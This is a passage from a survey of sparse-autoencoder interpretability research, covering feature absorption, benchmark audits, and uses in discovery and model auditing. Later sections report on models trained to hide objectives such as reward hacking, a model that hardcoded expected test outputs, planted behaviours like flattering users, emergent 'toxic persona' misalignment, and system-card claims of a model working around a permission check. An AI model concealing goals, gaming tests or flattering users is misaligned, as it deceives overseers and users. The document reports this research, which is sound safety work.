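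To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a general latent fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. That latent's decoder direction pointed only slightly towards the "begins with S" direction that a linear probe had found. But it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent, so it added about as much of the "begins with S" direction.

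Removing the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing what remained had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first-letter information from this latent.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where one latent has a much larger effect than the others and the general latents do not fire at all. But spelling may be an unusually bad case, since every word implies its first letter.

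Feature splitting and a related problem, feature composition, also reduce the number of active latents. In composition, one latent represents a combination of independent concepts. An SAE could describe ten colours and ten shapes using 20 latents with two active at a time, or using 100 latents such as "red triangle" with only one active at a time.

Absorption could explain some of the poor task results. A classifier that relies on one general latent will miss the absorbed cases, and clamping that latent to remove a subject may leave information about the subject in more specific latents. But absorption can occur without changing the reconstruction, so it can't readily explain why Smith and colleagues' linear probes did worse on the reconstruction than on the original activations.

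### Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to discourage absorption. Like the Russian dolls of the name, a Matryoshka SAE contains smaller SAEs inside larger ones. Leaving out a term that keeps latents from dying, its loss is

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. In the main experiment, m took five values from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents therefore had to reconstruct the activation as well as they could without help from the rest, which encouraged them to learn broad concepts.

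In the example above, suppose the latent for S-words is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. After absorption, the first group adds nothing for "short", so its squared error on that word is ‖g + s‖² = 2. If the general latent also fires on "short", only s is missing and the error is 1. Over the 20 tokens, absorption adds 20 to the first group's error. This protection depends on the order of the latents. If both are in the same group, every term of the loss includes both or neither, so absorption adds no error.

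On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70 percent, compared with 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the problems of large dictionaries came from short-sighted training objectives and were not fundamental. They have good evidence for this in the case of absorption. However, they compared their design, the Matryoshka SAE, with six other kinds of SAE and not with linear probes on the same activations, so their results do not show that it can compete with simpler methods on practical tasks.

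An SAE can also reduce absorption without getting most of its dictionary right. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, which include broad and narrow features. They compared each true direction with the most similar decoder direction. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity was only 0.31 for the Matryoshka SAE, the lowest of the four, and 0.64 for TopK. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

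### Information missing from the latents

A linear probe can use anything a linear function can read from the activation, but an SAE classifier can use only what the latents retain. According to Delisle and Tan, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict much of the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation the SAE leaves out.

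That would not be possible if the error were random noise. A missing latent is one simple explanation. If the dictionary has no latent for a unit direction u, the SAE leaves out the component of the activation x along u, (u·x)u, which is a linear function of x. The error may therefore include linear features that the SAE failed to learn. Error that no linear function can predict is harder to interpret. It might come from an encoder that activates the wrong latents, or from nonlinear structure.

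SAEs are especially likely to miss rare features. In an experiment on Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic synthetic data, all the SAEs mainly found common features. The rarest features in that data could appear in about one activation in 300,000, and the most common in about one in 16. If two such features are equally strong when active, a latent for the most common one removes about 20,000 times as much total error as a latent for the rarest. Training to reduce average error therefore does little to make an SAE learn the rare feature, even if it represents a dangerous request.

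Training SAEs on more relevant data helps only to some extent. In the harmful-intent test, they still fell short after training on chat data and on the probe's own prompts, so a lack of relevant prompts cannot be the only cause.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

If SAEs found a model's basic units, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add new ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. According to Bussmann and colleagues' summary, only about a third of the latents in a dictionary twice the size represented new concepts. The others covered concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

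Leask and his co-authors also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many latents broke down into more basic parts. Chanin and colleagues give an example from earlier work on this method, in which a latent for Einstein splits into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Neither level of description is obviously the correct one, and a concept with one latent in a small dictionary may be spread over dozens in a larger one, so it is hard to choose a dictionary in advance.

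Dictionaries of the same size also differ in the features they contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Delisle and Tan report that only about 30 percent of the latents had a match in another run. In their own experiments, Delisle and Tan counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. This threshold is lenient because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

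Bricken and colleagues found close matches in a second transformer for four latents, but they had picked those four because they were easy to analyse, so the matches gave little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

The disagreement may affect the individual latents more than the information they carry together. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that different runs largely recovered the same subspaces even when the individual latents did not match, just as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A classifier that combines many latents might therefore lose little if someone retrained the SAE. But reading or clamping a single latent depends on a particular choice of axes, which might differ after another training run.

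### When one direction dominates the activations

Delisle and Tan traced part of the disagreement between runs to massive activations, unusually large values that early layers write at certain tokens. These values help turn the tokens into "attention sinks", which attract attention from the rest of the text. They also make one direction dominate the variance, with 70 to 99.9 percent of it in the middle layers of the ten models studied.

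An SAE can reconstruct this direction in more than one way. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent with the decoder direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can reconstruct it equally well if each has an activation of about 8.3, because their second components cancel. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so if both latents fit within that limit, training favors neither solution.

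Removing one latent of the pair leaves (5, −6.7) or (5, 6.7), which has only half of the intended signal and a large error in a direction that should be zero. Delisle and Tan found that such errors caused most of the harm from removing important latents, since removing only the part outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 percent of the increase in loss across four models.

Researchers often choose the latents whose removal hurts the model most, but this method is misleading because many of those latents can be specific to one training run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

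An L1 penalty removes most of the problem because it penalizes total activation, which is 10 for the single latent in the example and about 16.7 for the pair. Adding the penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of matching latents among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Newer designs had dropped the penalty partly because it shrank large activations. This improved one measure but brought back an ambiguity that the older design had avoided.

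Delisle and Tan also proposed a correction called "bypass", which subtracts the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back after reconstruction. With this correction, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 latents in the affected models had a match in another run. The unexplained share of the remaining variance also fell, by anywhere from less than 1 percent to 34 percent.

Bypass helped less consistently on tasks. In one test, the researchers edited five important latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. The ordinary SAEs never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, while those with bypass succeeded 7.1, 37.5 and 2.0 percent of the time, respectively. On four text-classification tasks, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

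Massive activations also cannot explain the main negative results on language models. Most of those tests used Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope SAEs. When Delisle and Tan excluded the dominant direction, the unexplained share of variance for these SAEs typically rose by only 2 to 5 percent.

### Could the usual scores have revealed the problems?

Reconstruction error cannot detect absorption if the solutions with and without it reconstruct the activation equally well. Automated interpretability scores are unlikely to detect it either. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model must distinguish 50 texts on which a latent fires from 50 random texts on which it does not. Suppose one text in 100 has the concept and the latent misses a fifth of those texts. Then about one in 500 of the texts on which it doesn't fire has the concept, so about nine in ten tests will include no missed cases.

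Heap and others' 2025 results on randomly initialised transformers suggest that high scores can also come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues instead tested the scores using their partly random SAEs on an ordinary trained model. The table compares these versions with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier limited to one or five latents, where guessing gives 0.5. The causal editing score comes from the RAVEL test in SAEBench.

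| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version comes close to trained SAEs on every measure. The paper's abstract says that the restricted versions "match" trained SAEs, but that claim uses the best restricted version for each measure. In the paper's significance tests, trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

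The size of the dictionary helps explain the random encoder's probing score. Among 73,728 random detectors, some will correlate with a concept by chance. A modest probing score is therefore weak evidence that training produced a latent for that concept.

Korznikov and colleagues put more weight on the version whose decoder stays close to its random start. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true direction falling within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but a decoder direction could still partly match a true feature. If it combined 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a true feature perpendicular to that start, its cosine similarity with the feature would be 0.6, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The two versions with fixed random parts are therefore better controls than this one.

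The benchmarks also have faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking them during training and, where possible, comparing them with the true quality of SAEs on synthetic data.

Two measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed badly. Both test the effect of deleting a concept's latents. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also ran the spurious-correlation test on a perfect synthetic SAE with the true directions and activations. When ten latents were deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one, and when 500 were deleted, better SAEs tended to score lower.

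These are two of the measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had appeared strongest, so the case for using these SAEs now depends more on the absorption results, which Chanin did not audit. The finding that larger dictionaries were worse at removing spurious correlations is also less certain.

Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well. The most reliable version used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, but even that version did not reliably distinguish close variants of one design. Automated interpretability scores were fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check whether they tracked true quality because synthetic activations have no text to explain. The better benchmarks can reveal large differences between SAEs, but a good score on them does not show that an SAE will beat another method on a task.

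### Flawed training or mistaken assumptions?

Absorption and the failure to learn rare features both appear in data made entirely of sparse linear directions, where the superposition hypothesis holds exactly. They are therefore defects of current SAEs and not evidence against the hypothesis. The unstable latents that massive activations produce are also largely a problem with training, since a small change to the training objective removes most of them.

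A linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, so Gemma's activations contain a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Non-linear representation therefore can't be the main reason that SAEs did worse on that task. Smith and colleagues also doubt whether such concepts have short descriptions in the model's own terms. The probe's success doesn't resolve this doubt, because a probe can use a weighted sum of hundreds of smaller concepts, while a classifier restricted to 20 latents cannot.

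Even a simple fact may involve many latents. Hoang and colleagues automatically searched for a small set of latents that could change the country a model associates with a city. Across 5,000 examples, the search selected 12,900 latents in a ReLU SAE and 2,828 in a TopK SAE of the same size. These sets cover many countries, so no single edit needs all of them. But the large difference between the two SAEs suggests that the number of latents depends largely on the SAE's design.

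Engels and others argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Suppose a model represents the hours of the day as points on a circle. Each point's position takes two numbers to describe, so a single direction can't capture it. An SAE could cover the circle with several latents, each responding to a different stretch, but the data wouldn't determine where the stretches begin and end. SAEs of different sizes, or from different training runs, could therefore divide the circle differently.

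This would explain both the lack of fixed units and the disagreement between runs, but so would an objective that has several equally good solutions even when all features are linear. Neither finding shows which explanation is right. The synthetic experiments show that SAEs can fail when the assumptions hold, but they don't show that the assumptions hold in language models.

Steering also assumes that a latent has a similar effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues found that this is rarely true, especially for latents involved in copying words or following rules given in the prompt. If the model works this way, even a perfect dictionary would contain latents whose effects vary with context, and amplifying one would not reliably control what the model writes.

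## Where have SAE features proved useful?

In June 2025, three months after Google DeepMind's decision, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody could have named in advance than to working with known ones. Detecting harmful requests and making a model mention baseball are both tasks where the concept is already known. Most of the best results for SAEs come from finding concepts that weren't known beforehand. How much these results count in favour of SAEs depends on whether anyone tried to find the same things without one.

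### Known and unknown concepts

In discovery, researchers start with a question, such as "What makes people click on a headline?", and want a list of possible answers, whereas in the tests on probing, steering and unlearning they started with a concept and measured how well each method could act on it. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor might not know that surprise affects clicks.

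The simpler methods that did better in those tests can't produce such a list, because a linear probe needs labels for a chosen concept and a steering prompt has to name the concept. The negative results therefore don't show whether SAEs are good at discovering concepts.

Errors also matter less in discovery. A latent that misses a fifth of the relevant texts is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can test by labeling the texts for the concept directly, without using the latent.

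Testing the hypotheses that SAE latents suggest can rule out false leads, but it can't uncover a concept that has no latent, because that concept never becomes a hypothesis. SAEs mainly learn common features, so they may be least helpful for finding rare and dangerous behaviour. Failing to find a behaviour with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider the known-concept tasks more important. They also don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive on those tasks, and cite the steering results of Arad and colleagues. But distinguishing these tasks from discovery only explains where SAEs have underperformed. To show that SAEs are good at discovery, researchers have to compare them with other discovery methods.

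### Hypotheses from labelled text

The clearest comparison of this kind comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five people wrote the position paper, so its main example is their own method, HypotheSAEs. The method starts with texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and their clicks, and has three steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text.
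2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that leaves only a few latents in use.
3. Have a language model describe what activates each remaining latent.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks". The second step uses labels to select latents, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for their SAE probes. But their probes used the latents to classify new texts, whereas Movva and colleagues use them only to find a description.

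A latent may predict the outcome even if its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the description can lose. Let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1, and define a latent's separation as the difference between the average outcome when it fires and when it doesn't. The separation of the described concept is defined in the same way, and

concept's separation ≥ latent's separation − δ

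δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m is the smaller of the latent's recall (the share of texts with the concept on which it fires) and its precision (the share of texts on which it fires that contain the concept). The denominator q is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share of texts on which the latent does not fire.

Suppose a latent fires on 10 percent of headlines, and these succeed 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest, giving a separation of 0.30. If the two shares are 90 and 85 percent, δ is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, so the concept has a separation of at least 0.13. If the lower share were 60 percent, δ would be at least 0.4, which exceeds 0.30, so the result would not guarantee any separation for the concept. The guarantee therefore requires an accurate description as well as a predictive latent.

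Movva and colleagues tested the method on headlines and their engagement, congressional speeches and the speaker's party, and restaurant reviews and their ratings. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of the three baselines. It also recovered more of the known answers in synthetic data than the baselines did. It was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods based on language models, and cost about as much as a standard topic model.

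According to Peng and colleagues, the alternatives included prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting short phrases, and selecting dimensions of the embeddings without an SAE. People also rated the SAE hypotheses as more helpful. This is good evidence that the SAE helped, though individual embedding dimensions are as weak a baseline as individual neurons. The advantage over prompting may also have shrunk, since Movva and colleagues attributed prompting's poor results partly to the small number of examples a language model could consider at once.

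A statistically significant hypothesis still shows only a correlation. For example, a phrase may predict a speaker's party because both depend on the year of the speech. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers control for such factors when selecting latents. Economists have also taken up the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines concepts from SAEs with methods for testing many hypotheses at once.

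### Differences between datasets

SAEs can also help when there is no outcome to predict. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses them to search large collections of text for unexpected patterns. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and DeepMind's March post.

The method runs each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records the highest activation of each of an SAE's 65,536 latents. To compare two datasets, the researchers look for the latents whose frequencies differ most between them. This is a way of studying data, and because the reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the texts, it works even on texts from models whose activations are secret.

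Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to compare answers from the chat model Grok-4 with those of nine other models. The SAE features suggested that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often, and a language model that read the answers confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points. Across several such comparisons, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than those from two methods that used only a language model, and those two methods cost two to eight times as much.

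In another test, the researchers hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the patterns, while a language model found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

Jiang and colleagues also used the method to study a real model, Tulu-3. They found that mathematics prompts in a particular format, which appeared in its training data, triggered the phrase "I hope it is correct" in its answers. Anyone can confirm such a finding without an SAE by giving the model prompts with and without the format.

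The advantage of SAEs is less clear for debugging a labelled dataset. SAE latents helped both Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind's team find flaws in their data, but logistic regression could also expose the flaws that Kantamneni and colleagues found. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper by Kempf and others, including Nanda and Conmy, suggests that language-model methods may also be catching up on comparisons between models.

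### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known SAE result concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and others had discovered this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law and other subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

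Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation had increased most. They then steered the original model with each latent and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making too much of the text incoherent.

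The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, fired on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers proposed that the model had learned from ordinary text to imitate such characters, and that training on bad advice strengthened these personas because they make bad advice more likely.

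Steering confirmed that the latents affected behaviour. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. There was also evidence that didn't depend on the SAE. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

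Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they are describing their experience rather than a measured comparison. An obvious baseline would have been the average difference in activations between the two models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and others in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space, which supports the idea of a shared cause. The SAE's particular contribution was to separate the change into parts, such as toxicity and sarcasm, that a person could recognise from examples.

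The latent may also give an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the usual test. That test first detected misalignment at 25 percent bad examples for health advice and 75 percent for code. However, a company could monitor the same direction with a probe, and the researchers already knew which latent to watch.

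It is harder to find a problem that nobody has noticed. When Wang and colleagues compared activations on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 whose activation had increased most. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 could have become suspicious, but the steering test required a known misbehaviour to measure. They also describe their case as relatively easy, because the behaviour was obvious and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

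### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Anthropic continued to develop the approach with transcoders, which are related to SAEs and which Google DeepMind later included in Gemma Scope 2. In March 2025, Lindsey and others studied what they called the "biology" of a language model by connecting transcoder latents into attribution graphs, which map how a model reaches an answer.

Peng and colleagues describe two of the findings. In the first, the model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had selected its rhyme before starting the second. In the other, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a latent that represented a sum ending in 5 with one that represented a sum of about 40 and about 50, which gave 95.

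These are good examples of discovery, because few people would have guessed the details. Lindsey and others came to suspect the rhyme planning from the graph, then confirmed it by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues mention no attempt to make either discovery with a simpler method. Someone who already suspected that the model planned its rhymes could have trained a probe to predict the final word from the activations at the end of the first line.

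These outputs take expertise to read. Anthropic conceded in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". The post announced a newer method that trains a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

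### Searching for hidden objectives

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask other teams to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes a prominent example. The researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it.

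This was a realistic test of discovery, but the number of successful teams doesn't show how much the SAE contributed. The study also used methods that need no access to activations, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A controlled comparison is difficult with people because a team that already knows the answer can't repeat the test without the SAE.

AI agents avoid this problem because researchers can start each attempt afresh. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* and reported that they had uncovered hidden goals in tests. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used an agent to compare 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained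 not to confess to it.

Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. In that tool, a second language model wrote many different openings, and the target model continued them as plain text outside the chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target model.

The most successful case for the SAE was a model that was subtly biased against regulating AI. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But for the versions of this model in the table, trained on documents describing the behaviour, three other tools worked better:

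| Tools available to the agent | Successes in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| Chat and SAE | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 14 |
| Chat and automated prefilling, which supplies the start of the target's reply | 15 |
| Chat and automated text completion | 15 |

The agent sometimes failed to use the SAE's output. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE's output included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have made better use of this clue.

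Sheshadri and colleagues also restricted the SAE tool, which showed the agent latents from 50 generic prompts and didn't let it choose new text to examine. Tool design can matter a great deal on this benchmark. One of the steering tools, meant to make the target more honest, did worse than chat alone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a redesigned version succeeded 83 to 91 percent of the time on two groups of models, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original. A redesigned SAE tool might do better too, but nobody appears to have shown this on AuditBench.

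### Explaining ordinary behaviour, and the use in system cards

Researchers had planted the behaviours in these games. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kinds of tools help to explain behaviour that arises by itself. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, such as odd coding mistakes, then edited the prompts and measured whether each edit changed the behaviour.

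An AI agent read the original conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would make a difference. Some agents could also examine the activations with an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. The paper version, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), specifies that the agents could make five requests. Each SAE request covered up to 32 tokens and returned the 15 most active latents for each token, with descriptions.

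None of the tools improved the predictions. This held across two target models, three model families as the predicting agent, and several attempts to help the agents use the tools better. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation, but almost never showed that one caused the other. The test excluded steering, which Wang and colleagues had used to establish cause and effect for the toxic persona latent.

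This result is relevant to system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, say that the company often uses such tools in its system cards. They quote claims from recent cards that a model considered its workaround for a permission check legitimate, or knew that its code was hiding misbehaviour. They do not say which of these claims came from SAEs.

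Such claims usually imply something about causes. For example, a model's belief that a shortcut was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them. They note that the behaviours in system cards are often more sophisticated than those in their test, and may be easier to recognise in the activations. But most of the case studies in the cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added.

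## How long did the checks take, and why did they come late?

The comparisons with simpler methods came 2 to 27 months after the early claims about SAEs, depending on the claim. The table gives the number of calendar months from each claim or release to each comparison.

| Comparison | Conjecture's toy-data report, December 2022 | "Towards Monosemanticity", October 2023 | "Scaling Monosemanticity", May 2024 | Gemma Scope, August 2024 |
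|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, with fine-tuning, October 2024 | 22 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Steering, with prompting (AxBench), January 2025 | 25 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Detecting harmful requests, with linear probes (Google DeepMind), March 2025 | 27 | 17 | 10 | 7 |

These figures can be off by almost a month. "Towards Monosemanticity" appeared on 4 October 2023, so a paper from late January 2025 came nearly 16 months later, and anything published in March 2025 came less than 18 months later. Smith and colleagues cited Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study in their March post, so that study also appeared within 18 months.

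The checks took more than two years only if counted from December 2022, which isn't a fair starting point. Conjecture reported success on artificial data then, but its results on a language model were unclear, so there was no practical claim to check. October 2023 is a fairer start for detecting concepts, because two groups had by then found interpretable latents in language models and suggested uses for them. For steering, May 2024 is fairer still, because Anthropic then had SAEs on a model that could follow instructions. Researchers who couldn't afford to train good SAEs had to wait for Gemma Scope.

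The length of the delay also depends on which check is taken as the end point. Marks and colleagues used SAEs to remove an unwanted clue from a classifier in March 2024, only five months after "Towards Monosemanticity". In April, Google DeepMind reported steering trials on GPT-2 XL, an old model that was not trained to follow instructions. In May, Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared SAEs with dictionaries built from labels. A workshop paper later that year had a favourable result in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (IOI is the task with Alice and Bob).

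Researchers were testing SAEs on tasks well before October 2024. But these tests used small models or artificial tasks, and most didn't compare SAEs with the method people would otherwise use in practice. The unlearning test and Anthropic's bioweapons classifier, both from October 2024, came much closer to a realistic comparison.

A year is not long to wait for checks on a new scientific method. The delay looks serious because researchers put so much work into SAEs in the meantime, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest dictionaries, Gemma Scope and at least ten new designs.

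### Casper's predictions

Some people had asked for such comparisons earlier. In 2023, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a series of posts called the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", which criticised mechanistic interpretability for struggling to produce useful tools. In a later instalment, *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), he listed papers going back to 2016 that called for interpretability to be useful and competitive in practice.

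SAE researchers knew about this kind of criticism. Nanda and Casper both gave feedback on another critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. In December 2023, Nanda took part in a published dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). One participant counted the new dictionary-learning results in the field's favour but still thought current work was "very far from being useful", partly because it explained so little of models' performance.

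On 5 May 2024, Casper predicted what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. "Scaling Monosemanticity" came out 16 days later, and Casper scored his predictions the same day. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on a prediction-market website, preserves their wording, shortened here:

| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
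| People inspect the texts that activate latents | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Running the model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
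| They do the same for a new fault that was not in the data | 5% | No |
| The SAE detects anomalies without special training | 15% | No |
| Researchers train the model to withstand harmful changes to its latents | 10% | No |
| Researchers make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the latents | 5% | No |

Casper wrote that the paper had fallen short of his expectations and gave it a score of −0.74. An item with probability p earned 1 − p if it happened and −p if it did not, so the score is simply the number that happened minus the number he expected:

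3 − (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The shortfall is therefore less than one item. If the seven unlikely items were independent, his probabilities implied a one-in-three chance that none would happen. The predictions are better evidence that he understood what kind of paper Anthropic would write than that the paper was a surprising failure.

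Casper's main complaint was that the evidence came from "streetlight" demonstrations, meaning that the researchers had looked where success was easiest. When a reader asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task, he answered that a better test would start from a list of edits fixed in advance and compare SAEs with other ways of making those edits. AxBench ran much the same kind of test eight months later, using concepts sampled from a public list. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic had not checked whether clamping its sycophancy latents changed the model's score on sycophancy benchmarks.

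Traders on Manifold bet on whether at least eight of the ten items would be publicly achieved by 26 May 2025 with a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved "no" after its creator presumed that this hadn't happened and invited objections. The result is weak evidence, because the market was small and eight successes would have required five of the seven unlikely items.

In October 2024, Casper became more hopeful. Nanda had set up a forecasting question on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a downstream task within about a year, and Casper thought the forecast of 63 percent was too low. He also published eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which required SAEs to compete with suitable baselines. He gave the highest probability, 60 percent, to the prediction that researchers would use SAEs to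 find and fix a harmful behaviour about as well as fine-tuning and unlearning methods could.

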